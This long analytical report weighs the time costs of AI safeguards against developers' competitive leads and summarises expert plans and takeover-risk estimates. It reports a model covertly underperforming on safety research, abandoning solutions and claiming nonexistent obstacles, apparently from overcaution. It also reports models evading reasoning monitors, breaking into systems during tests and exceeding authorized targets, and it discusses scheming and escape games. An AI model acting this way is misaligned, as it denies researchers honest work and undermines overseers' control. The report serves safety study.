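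The other meaning comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then compared how well a monitor could predict their behavior at equal levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more inference compute, and the tax is the slight gain in capability that a developer gives up by not using that compute to let the larger model reason for longer. OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't count the additional time users would wait for an answer.

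OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models, released in September 2026, could under adversarial conditions evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. A developer might now have to give up more capability to keep a model's reasoning as readable as that of earlier models.

### Waiting

Testing before release can take weeks. METR spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. Testing may delay a launch by less than that, because a company can prepare the launch while evaluators work. A cautious developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*.

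OpenAI's delay with Astra in 2026 is better documented. After agents running a cybersecurity test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

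The release came 27 days after the warning. The wait after the warning delayed Astra by at most that long, and probably by less, since the model would have needed some ordinary preparation anyway. The earlier training pause may have added to the delay. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, but it still presented Astra at release as better than every rival's model. A company in that position could evidently tolerate the pause.

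Legally required testing appears to be cheap relative to training. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. Based on the budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year, it assumes a company would spend $25 million on similar work. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of a training run, which it puts at $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies suggested that the figure would be nearer 1%, because most of the cost lies in complexity, staff and delay. For a $1 billion run, the same $25 million would be 2.5%.

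### Costs in months of lead

A percentage of compute can be turned into time if one knows how long a developer takes to make the progress that a doubling of compute would bring. If that takes *d* months, a safeguard that raises the compute bill by a fraction *x* sets the developer back by

*d* × log₂(1 + *x*) months.

IFP estimates that 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, which implies that *d* is about 3.25. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with one to two years, which implies that *d* is between 3.6 and 7.2. The table uses the lowest and highest of these values.

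| Safeguard | Assumed increase in total compute | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| Legally required testing | 1% | 1 to 3 days |
| Newer output classifiers, if half of compute serves users | 0.5% | 1 to 2 days |
| First output classifiers, same assumption | 12% | 16 to 35 days |
| Monitoring of agents, if half of compute is monitored | 10% | 14 to 30 days |
| Monitoring of agents, if all of it is | 20% | 26 to 58 days |

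These setbacks happen once. If both developers increase their compute at the same rate, one that always spends 10% more than its rival stays the same distance behind where it would have been. The calculation also assumes that compute used to serve customers could have gone into research, which is only partly true.

Monitoring is the most important entry. Its setback of 14 to 30 days would use up between a quarter and half of a company's two-month lead over its nearest competitor before the company could slow down at all. The United States as a whole has a longer lead over China and could tolerate the same setback. A two-week training pause delays a developer by at most two weeks and perhaps far less, judging by Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a few days.

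Losses of ability are harder to convert into time. If the 22.6 points that reasoning training added to s1.1-32B represented a year of progress, the 7 points lost to SafeChain would equal nearly four months, and the 31 points lost to short refusals about sixteen. The one-year figure is invented, but under any similar assumption a crude training method would delay a developer more than all the safeguards in the table combined. A developer therefore has a strong reason to invest in a better method before worrying about how long testing takes.

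### Why the price depends on the pace of progress

These figures all describe oversight of current systems by current overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or resist a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers tried to find a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge heard two debaters argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspected programs for hidden sabotage, and in Wargames it tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping a company.

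The researchers rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard whose score in a game is *D* points below Houdini's should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

which is 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200 and 9% for 400. They then compared skill in the games with the models' general ability, as rated by a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

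From these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points above it in general ability. They allowed for oversight in stages, where the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model checks the next, and every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, the predicted success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Predicted success generally fell further as the gap grew.

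That gap depends partly on the pace of progress. A developer needs time to test a new model before trusting it to oversee others, and frontier models keep improving in the meantime. If they gain *v* points a year and testing an overseer takes *τ* years, the overseer will be about *vτ* points behind the systems it has to check. With 200 points of progress a year and six months of testing, the gap is 100 points. If progress doubles, the gap becomes 200, and in an otherwise even game the Guard's chance of winning falls from 36% to 24%. To get back to 36%, the developer must test its overseers in three months instead of six or halve its own speed. A six-month lead would allow that slowdown for only a year. Faster progress therefore makes the same quality of oversight harder to maintain, even if each check takes no more resources than before.

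Faster progress also gives oversight more chances to fail in a given period. Suppose each new generation of AI brings a 5% chance that oversight fails permanently. The cumulative chance of failure reaches 50% after about 13.5 generations, which takes nearly seven years if a generation lasts six months but a little over two years if it lasts two months. However, more frequent generations may differ less from one another, which would lower the risk of each.

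The games are better evidence for the general direction of this argument than for any particular number. Researchers told the models to misbehave and used tasks much simpler than real ones. The pattern also varied between games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability improved the Guard's play more than Houdini's, so a gap of a given size might matter less among stronger models. Backdoor Code showed the opposite because stronger models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, not because they hid it better.

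### What a month of delay buys

A month of waiting is useful only if safety work gets done in it. AI now does much of that work, which should make each month more productive. But as Anthropic pointed out in its plan for repeated audits, a developer that can't trust the AI systems doing it must either do without its best tools or risk letting them sabotage the work.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case of this kind. Its staff had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on measuring sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem.

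OpenAI tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The technical content in each pair was the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented the work as either safety research or research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

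Open refusals explain little of this gap. It was still 5 points when OpenAI excluded them, and 4.7 when it also excluded cases where Astra's reasoning revealed a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's findings at length, reports that an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious, since safety research often involves things a model learns to avoid, such as training another model to evade a monitor. The gap appeared during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not establish the exact cause.

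If Astra did all of a company's safety research and real work suffered as much as the test tasks, a month of delay would yield as much safety research as Astra could do in about 19 days if it worked as well on safety as on capabilities. A six-month lead would yield less than four months' worth. The real loss is probably smaller, because people do some of the research and can switch models once they notice a problem. But a researcher who doesn't notice the problem may conclude that a promising safety method has failed, which could be worse than losing time.

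There is some evidence of what OpenAI's own delay achieved. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, these figures compare two different models rather than the same model before and after the delay, and OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement. The delay also held up some of OpenAI's research, although the company gave safety work priority when it moved projects to its more secure systems.

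### What customers will pay for

A safeguard that costs money doesn't always put a developer at a disadvantage. A business that lets an agent update its customer records wants the agent to keep to that job. So OpenAI advertises on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in tests for overreach, compared with 48% for Sol without its usual safeguards. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to pay for much of that improvement even if it had no concern about catastrophe. It would have the same reason to pay for accuracy, honest reports of unfinished work and protection against costly mistakes.

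When safety checks wrongly refuse or interrupt a task, customers who lose work have a reason to try a competitor with looser checks. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that appear unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

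Customers have even less reason to pay for safeguards they never see. Monitoring a model during training, holding back a large training run and choosing a smaller model because its reasoning is easier to read all reduce risks that fall mostly on other people. Buyers notice only that the product is later, slower or more expensive. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept these disadvantages, but one without a lead needs its rivals to accept them too. For example, no company would fall behind if they all spent 20% more on monitoring.

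Security falls between these groups. The measures that keep a hostile AI inside a data center also keep foreign spies out, which offsets part of the expense by protecting the developer's lead.

The market also rewards only the safety customers can observe. They will quickly find out if an agent deletes the wrong files, but they cannot tell whether it does worse work on safety research inside OpenAI. Competition gives a developer good reason to make a classifier cheaper, as Anthropic did, and customers benefit when the classifier wrongly blocks fewer requests. But they would not notice if a cheaper monitor for internal research missed more of what it should catch.

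## Expert estimates of how long a lead is needed

Today's safeguards delay a developer by days or weeks, but researchers who plan for much more capable AI expect the safety work to take months or years. Their figures are judgments, because nobody has yet made such a system safe and measured how long it took.

### Half as long again

Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

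If the reckless project takes *T* months, the careful one needs at least

min(*T*/2, 24)

extra months. A 12-month project needs 6 more. A 60-month project needs 24, because half of 60 is above the two-year limit. To finish first, the careful project must start with a lead at least that long. *T* counts only the time that remains at full speed, so the rule asks for much less once AI has made research faster. If a reckless developer could finish in four months, the careful one needs only two more.

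Yudkowsky bases part of his case on other kinds of engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has paid about 100 times the usual price per line for nearly bug-free software. He also argues that engineers who don't know which part of an AI system will fail have to strengthen every part. They must also build monitoring tools, and perhaps a separate AI to inspect the first one. People have to approve each major step, which limits how fast the system can work. When something strange happens, the team has to stop and find the cause instead of trying patches until the system runs again.

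The comparisons are better evidence that safety takes extra time than that it takes 50% more time. Some of them measure money instead of time, and a rich developer can sometimes save time by hiring more people. A company that cuts corners also needs its product to work, so it will do some of the same testing for commercial reasons. On the other hand, 50% is a minimum, and the project it describes may still fail nearly three times in four. One commenter on Arbital thought any experienced software manager would doubt that the careful version could take only 1.5 times as long.

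### More than a year, in secret

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has called for a longer lead. The introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* lists what MIRI thinks humanity needs from the first group to build AGI. The group must care a great deal about safety and have enough of an advantage in resources, including unpublished ideas, that it can hope to finish more than a year before anyone else. It must also keep its work secret, or it will lose that lead as soon as it gains it. It needs the year to make the AI safe and then use it to stop less careful developers, as in Yudkowsky's plan for a limited task AI.

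The list, which a MIRI researcher wrote in July 2017, describes events that could use up the time. An imaginary company, DeepAI, could get its system to improve itself within a year if it didn't care about the consequences, but it does care, and it keeps finding reasons to redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

DeepAI might want an alarm that goes off when the system has a forbidden kind of thought, but find that the system's thoughts are scattered across too many parts for any tool to collect. It might want to give the system a particular job, but the system has only ever learned from huge numbers of scored examples, and none exist for that job. It might want the system to ask people for guidance, but need many months to build a tool that translates the system's questions into terms people can understand. Or it might learn that outsiders can easily trick the system, which would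 also take many months to fix.

A developer who plans for the average delay from such problems will often run out of time. Suppose there are ten possible problems, each has a 20% chance of occurring, and each takes four months to fix, one after another. The expected delay is eight months. But there is about a one-in-three chance of three or more problems, so a developer with an eight-month lead would lose it about a third of the time. With a 12-month lead, the chance falls to about 12%. (The numbers are invented, and a large company could fix some problems in parallel.)

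The list's author has since warned against taking it too seriously, since it contains the first things one person thought of on one day. The author thinks the real difficulty comes earlier, when developers may see clearly that their system is hostile but have no idea how to change it.

Some items on the list are also out of date. A fairly cheap monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can now serve as an alarm for dangerous thoughts, although OpenAI's Astra can sometimes evade such a monitor. Other items still look realistic. OpenAI could not find the exact cause of Astra's poor work on safety research, and a developer that has to find such a cause before continuing could easily lose months.

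### Plans A to E

In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted plans by how much time political support might allow and worked out what a developer could do in that time, rather than estimating how long the safety work would take.

Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years, enough for a very large investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for a concentrated safety effort. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months working on misalignment, then makes a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. In a handoff, people let AI systems take over AI development, including building their own successors and deciding strategy.

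In Plan D, the company as a whole cares little about the problem. A small team with limited compute tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody in the company works on the danger, so those who are worried do best to build political support.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Greenblatt's 2026 estimates for closely related versions of the plans between them as about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D.

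By these estimates, a company that has a few months and is willing to use them reduces the risk by 25 percentage points compared with Plan D. Ten years of international cooperation would reduce it by only another 13 points. This fits Greenblatt's advice to focus on Plans C and D, where the outcome depends heavily on a company's staff and leaders.

The ten years in Plan A exist because the countries involved agree to wait, so nobody needs a lead. The time in Plans B and C lasts only as long as rivals remain behind.

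### Spending a lead of one to twelve months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of AI Futures Project later wrote a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months.

The roadmap advises the company, by default, to keep improving its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, if people could trust it. The company should then stop increasing the AI's general capability and spend most of its lead on this pause. Pausing later makes better use of the time, but the company has to keep control of its AI until then, so it should stop earlier if its controls are failing. If its security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, the company loses almost nothing by slowing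 down early, because its rivals slow down too.

During the pause, researchers need to find out whether the AI is ready for the handoff. Their main worry is scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers and behaves well whenever it thinks they are testing it. Ordinary tests can't reliably detect this, so researchers test countermeasures on models they have built to scheme or caught scheming. Once they have some confidence that the AI isn't scheming, they write tests of whether it does honest, competent work on problems that are hard to check. They train the AI on some of these tests and use the rest to check whether the improvement carries over.

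Throughout this period, the company relies on AI it doesn't fully trust. Greenblatt and Larsen think the worst danger before the handoff is that this AI will plant hidden goals in its successor, and the second worst is that it will sabotage the safety research.

The company also has to keep some of its lead for after the handoff, when its AI must make each new version safe while competitors race. Suppose the company is six months ahead and spends four months on the pause. By the earlier formula, *L*/*c*, the remaining two months would let its AI advance 20% more slowly than a rival for ten months before the rival caught up. The AI has to deal with the rival before then. If the safety method slows development little enough, the company can give it away and expect competitors to use it. Otherwise, it has to outrun them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them.

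Greenblatt and Larsen write that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, and they recommend it only for a company with few resources to spend on safety.

Greenblatt and Larsen also describe an option that needs no lead at all, which they call self-immolation. The company stops improving its AI, lets its rivals overtake it, puts everything into safety research and offers the results to whoever is ahead. However, the new leader may not use them. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to do this, but that it may look like the morally correct choice in hindsight.

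### Planning for almost no lead

Many companies would not carry out even Plan C. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organization, plans for a company that is in a great hurry and doesn't take misalignment seriously, but has ten employees who do.

Shlegeris contrasts this with the standard people usually have in mind when they discuss safe deployment. A developer meeting that standard would want less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safety measures. Shlegeris expects competition to prevent most developers from being this careful.

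The ten employees can use only measures that take few resources and don't interfere with others, because the company will remove anything that slows its other staff. Shlegeris imagines them with about 3% of the company's compute. Based on the earlier estimates of how long it takes to match a doubling of compute, giving up 3% sets a company back by four to ten days, so the plan needs almost no lead.

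Other researchers doubted that the ten would get so much. One reasoned that ten people out of a thousand researchers might expect 1%, and would probably get nearer 0.3%, because the company would find their work less useful than other projects. The same critic thought almost every useful safety measure makes someone's work harder. One possible exception was reviewing AI agents' actions inside the company after they had finished, which interrupts fewer people than approving each step. This is much weaker than the oversight most safety plans assume, because a reviewer may discover a harmful action too late to stop it.

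Shlegeris also suggests that if the reckless company is ahead, careful companies might do more good by producing safety research that the leader could easily adopt than by making their own, less capable systems safer. Whether the leader adopts this research will depend largely on the same ten people.

### A 40% risk as the better outcome

In August 2026, AI Futures Project illustrated how much a government could reduce the risk of AI takeover by slowing its own companies. The United States would require each company to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk from its work stays below a set limit. Embedded evaluators would estimate that risk for the period ahead. In the example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and the safety-case rules cut that chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

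The group offered these numbers only as an example. It assumed that AI, at full speed, would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It also assumed that three companies are at the frontier, that the evaluators judge the risk correctly, and that companies respond by becoming safer.

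AI Futures Project converts the 40% into an average limit of roughly 1% a month. If each company's risk is constant and independent of the others', the total over *m* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)^(3*m*),

where *h* is one company's monthly risk. With *h* at 1% and *m* at 18, the total is 42%, close to the stated figure. A full-speed risk of 75% over the same 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month.

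However, the rules are meant to lengthen the period. If pacing stretched it to 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to stay under about 0.6% a month. More time therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls faster than the number of months grows.

Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But AI Futures Project thinks companies may find 1% very hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

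### The two scenarios

AI Futures Project has also written two long scenarios that show what might happen given different amounts of time. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates its own development in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China race and people lose control. In the other, the United States slows down and uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to control the supply of compute, and only a few people keep control of the AI. *AI 2040*, published in 2026, describes the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

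The later scenario, called Plan A, recommends a much longer delay. It describes what its writers think should happen, not what they expect. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause new training and resume it in 2030 under shared rules. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field, and superintelligence comes in 2040 instead of 2030. Nearly all AI research is public, because countries that have agreed to wait have to show one another that they are waiting. MIRI wanted secrecy, which a group needs if its plan depends on being ahead.

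The scenario also shows how Plan C might go. The leading US company reluctantly pauses, but its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and still move comfortably faster than China. AI resumes improving itself, and the story continues as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, assuming the country attempts each one from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the estimates. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the scenario's writers.

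| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's program and use the time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
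| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan C provides only about five weeks more than Plan D, but the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Going from C to C+ adds nearly five months but only 5 points, so the extra weeks alone can't explain the first gain. A company that chooses Plan C also takes the danger seriously, and in Lifland's estimates that appears to matter more than the length of the pause. Under Plan D, the whole world puts 200 researcher-years into safety during this period, compared with a million under Plan A.

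Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The scenario's co-writers also disagree about Plan C. Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under that plan at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. That 50-point spread is slightly wider than the gap between the best and worst plans in Lifland's table.

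### Why the estimates differ

| Author | Date | Lead or extra time | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2017 | Half the remaining project, or 24 months if less | A better than 25% chance of an aligned AGI |
| MIRI | Introduction to a 2017 list | More than a year | Redesign and retraining, then stopping other developers |
| Shlegeris | 2025 | Almost none | Cheap measures by a few employees |
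| Greenblatt, Plan A | 2025 | About 10 years, by agreement | Extensive safety work and slow progress |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 2025 | 1 to 3 years | A safety effort with government help |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2025 | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick handoff |
| Greenblatt and Larsen | 2026 | 1 to 12 months | Mostly a pause, with some time kept for after the handoff |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | 10 years' delay, by agreement | Learning to align AI before building superintelligence |
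| AI Futures Project, domestic rules | August 2026 | About a year | Cutting takeover risk from 75% to around 40% |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Yudkowsky and MIRI estimated how much time the work needs, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris mostly started from the time a developer might have and planned how best to use it. The figure of "two to nine months" is therefore not a claim that nine months is enough.

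The experts' underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Greenblatt and Larsen think researchers can probably make progress by ordinary trial and error once they have powerful AI to help, provided they can tell when the AI is scheming. MIRI thinks failure is very likely with systems as hard to understand as today's, whatever tests the developers run.

How much AI can help matters nearly as much. Suppose a team would need 24 months to do the safety work unaided. If AI made all of it ten times faster, the team would need 2.4 months, and the lower part of Greenblatt's Plan C range would just about cover it. But if a tenth of the work depended on human judgment that AI couldn't speed up, the team would need

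24 × (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 4.6 months,

and even infinitely fast AI could never bring this below 2.4. Greenblatt and Larsen expect to run into this limit. Beyond a certain level of capability, they think, smarter AI would produce no more usable safety research, because people would have to hold it back until they understood what it had done.

The last major difference concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing people. In the racing version of *AI 2040*, software research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of the year and 250 times by the end. At 25 times, a follower could cover in about a week what would now take six months. A leader that reached that speed a month before its rival could gain about two years' worth of progress at today's pace, but only if it didn't pause. A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead easier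 to extend but much harder to use for safety. It also strains oversight. *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* describes AI writing so much, so quickly, that the AI could run on the company's computers without anyone monitoring it.

Some experts doubt that takeoff will be so fast. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that AI research is moving toward full automation, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress or create severe risks. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, and recommend preparing for it without yet committing to it. A slower takeoff would give developers more time to notice and fix problems during normal development, so they would need a shorter lead.

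### If no lead is long enough

MIRI considers a lead of more than a year necessary but far from sufficient. A group would also need to have spent the preceding years working toward kinds of AI that are easier to align. The leading companies have built most of their systems by methods that MIRI considers too hard to understand, so a pause at the end would come too late.

People who share this view also doubt that AI can do the hardest safety research for its developers. They argue that any AI able to solve those problems would already be too dangerous to rely on. If so, a company with a nine-month lead would spend it collecting research that it had no good way to check.

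As an alternative, Greenblatt and Larsen consider making people more capable through whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human mind on a computer at high speed. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of massive effort after powerful AI arrives. That is much longer than any company's lead, and they call the approach "almost hopeless" under Plan C.

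The other is to stop everyone. MIRI's researchers now favor an international halt, which governments would have to enforce for as long as alignment takes. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to the idea and says a halt might turn out better than its own plan. It still favors a controlled slowdown because it predicts that a halt would break down, plausibly within a decade or so, and leave researchers with less experience of advanced AI when the race resumed.

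The choice between these views depends largely on whether people can get trustworthy safety research from AI that is nearly as capable as the systems they fear. Researchers can start to test that now by giving AI problems whose answers they know but have never published, and checking whether it solves them.

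## Measurements of the lead and attempts to verify it

A developer that plans to use its lead must first estimate how long it is. Most published estimates come from public tests of released models. Researchers combine the results into a single score and convert it into months.

### From test scores to months

A single test works badly as a clock. At first every model fails it, and a year or two later every good model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining 41 tests into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. The statistics come from schools, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the test is

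1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If α were 0.2, a model 10 points below the difficulty would score 12%, one 5 points above it would score 73%, and one 15 points above it would score 95%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the results together, which works as long as enough models have taken some of the same tests. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

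According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That is about 1.2 points a month, so dividing a gap in scores by 1.2 gives a rough lead in months.

In the other method, Epoch AI finds how far China is behind on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and looking up when the best US model was last at that level or below, treating scores within one point as equal. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it scored 157.3. The US had passed that level on March 5 with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was 4.4 months.

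One day earlier, the same method would have given a lag of 7.1 months. China's best model was then Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6, a score US models had passed in December 2025. The estimate fell by nearly three months overnight, although Chinese companies had not made that much progress in a day. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model, then drops suddenly, so anyone who quotes a single figure should give its date.

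The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On the US trend line, those scores correspond to early December 2025 and mid-April 2026, so the lag could be from about three months to a little over seven. A developer that planned to use five months of lead for safety work could not tell from this range whether it had that much.

### The gaps in 2026

The table uses Epoch AI's scores up to mid-August 2026 and converts each gap at 14 points a year.

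| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
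| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so these figures don't show which was ahead. The best Chinese developer was about level with Google and slightly ahead of xAI and Meta, so only Anthropic and OpenAI held the "US lead over China".

Google's position in August overstated how far behind it was. Eleven weeks later it had the top model on a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Google had really needed four or five months to catch up, it would not have done so in less than three while its rivals were still improving. Part of the August gap must have come from the timing of Google's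 releases.

Google held first place for less than two weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis (2026) then ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Judging by the scores, OpenAI had probably taken first place from Anthropic in early September with the original Astra and lost it to Opus 5.5 later that month. If so, first place changed hands four times in about ten weeks. A company that planned to use its lead over other US developers for safety work would have had a few weeks for it.

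The gap between the United States and China has lasted longer. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap came at the start, because no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024. Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 months on the day of its release, which is close to the shortest gap on record.

A small difference in scores can still be a useful lead, because a percentage doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. Stanford University's AI Index declared in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). But on the ECI, Kimi K3 is about 3% below Claude Fable 5, and the frontier took more than four months to cover that distance.

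Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also matter because once a developer publishes the weights, no overseer can recall the model or monitor everyone who uses it. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. At the average rate of 14 points a year, though, 8 points would take nearly seven months, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about that many between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Converting points to months at an average rate can therefore be wrong by several months.

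The choice of index matters as much. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and matches the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 4.5 points lower than GPT-5.4, and the US frontier had passed GLM-5.2's level almost seven months before its release. Both methods are sensible and use the same release dates, but the ECI gives about twice the lead.

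### What the follower owes to the leader

These figures measure a lag while both sides are moving. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the raw US lead was four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. If both estimates are right, China would take 12 months to make progress that would take it four to eight months at its present pace, so a US halt would slow it to between a third and two-thirds of that pace. The rest of its present speed, also between a third and two-thirds, would come from the American frontier.

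AI Futures Project attributes this to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered first. If US companies halted research, they would have no new algorithms to leak, but they would probably keep selling their existing models, and Chinese companies could keep training on the outputs. Distillation would help less as Chinese models caught up, since training a model on the outputs of one about as good improves it little. Until then it might help a great deal, so the one-year estimate is less certain than the measured lag.

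A developer can protect a model from distillation by keeping it private, because nobody outside can then collect its outputs. But this also conceals how far ahead the developer is, so companies' interest in preserving a lead conflicts with governments' interest in measuring it.

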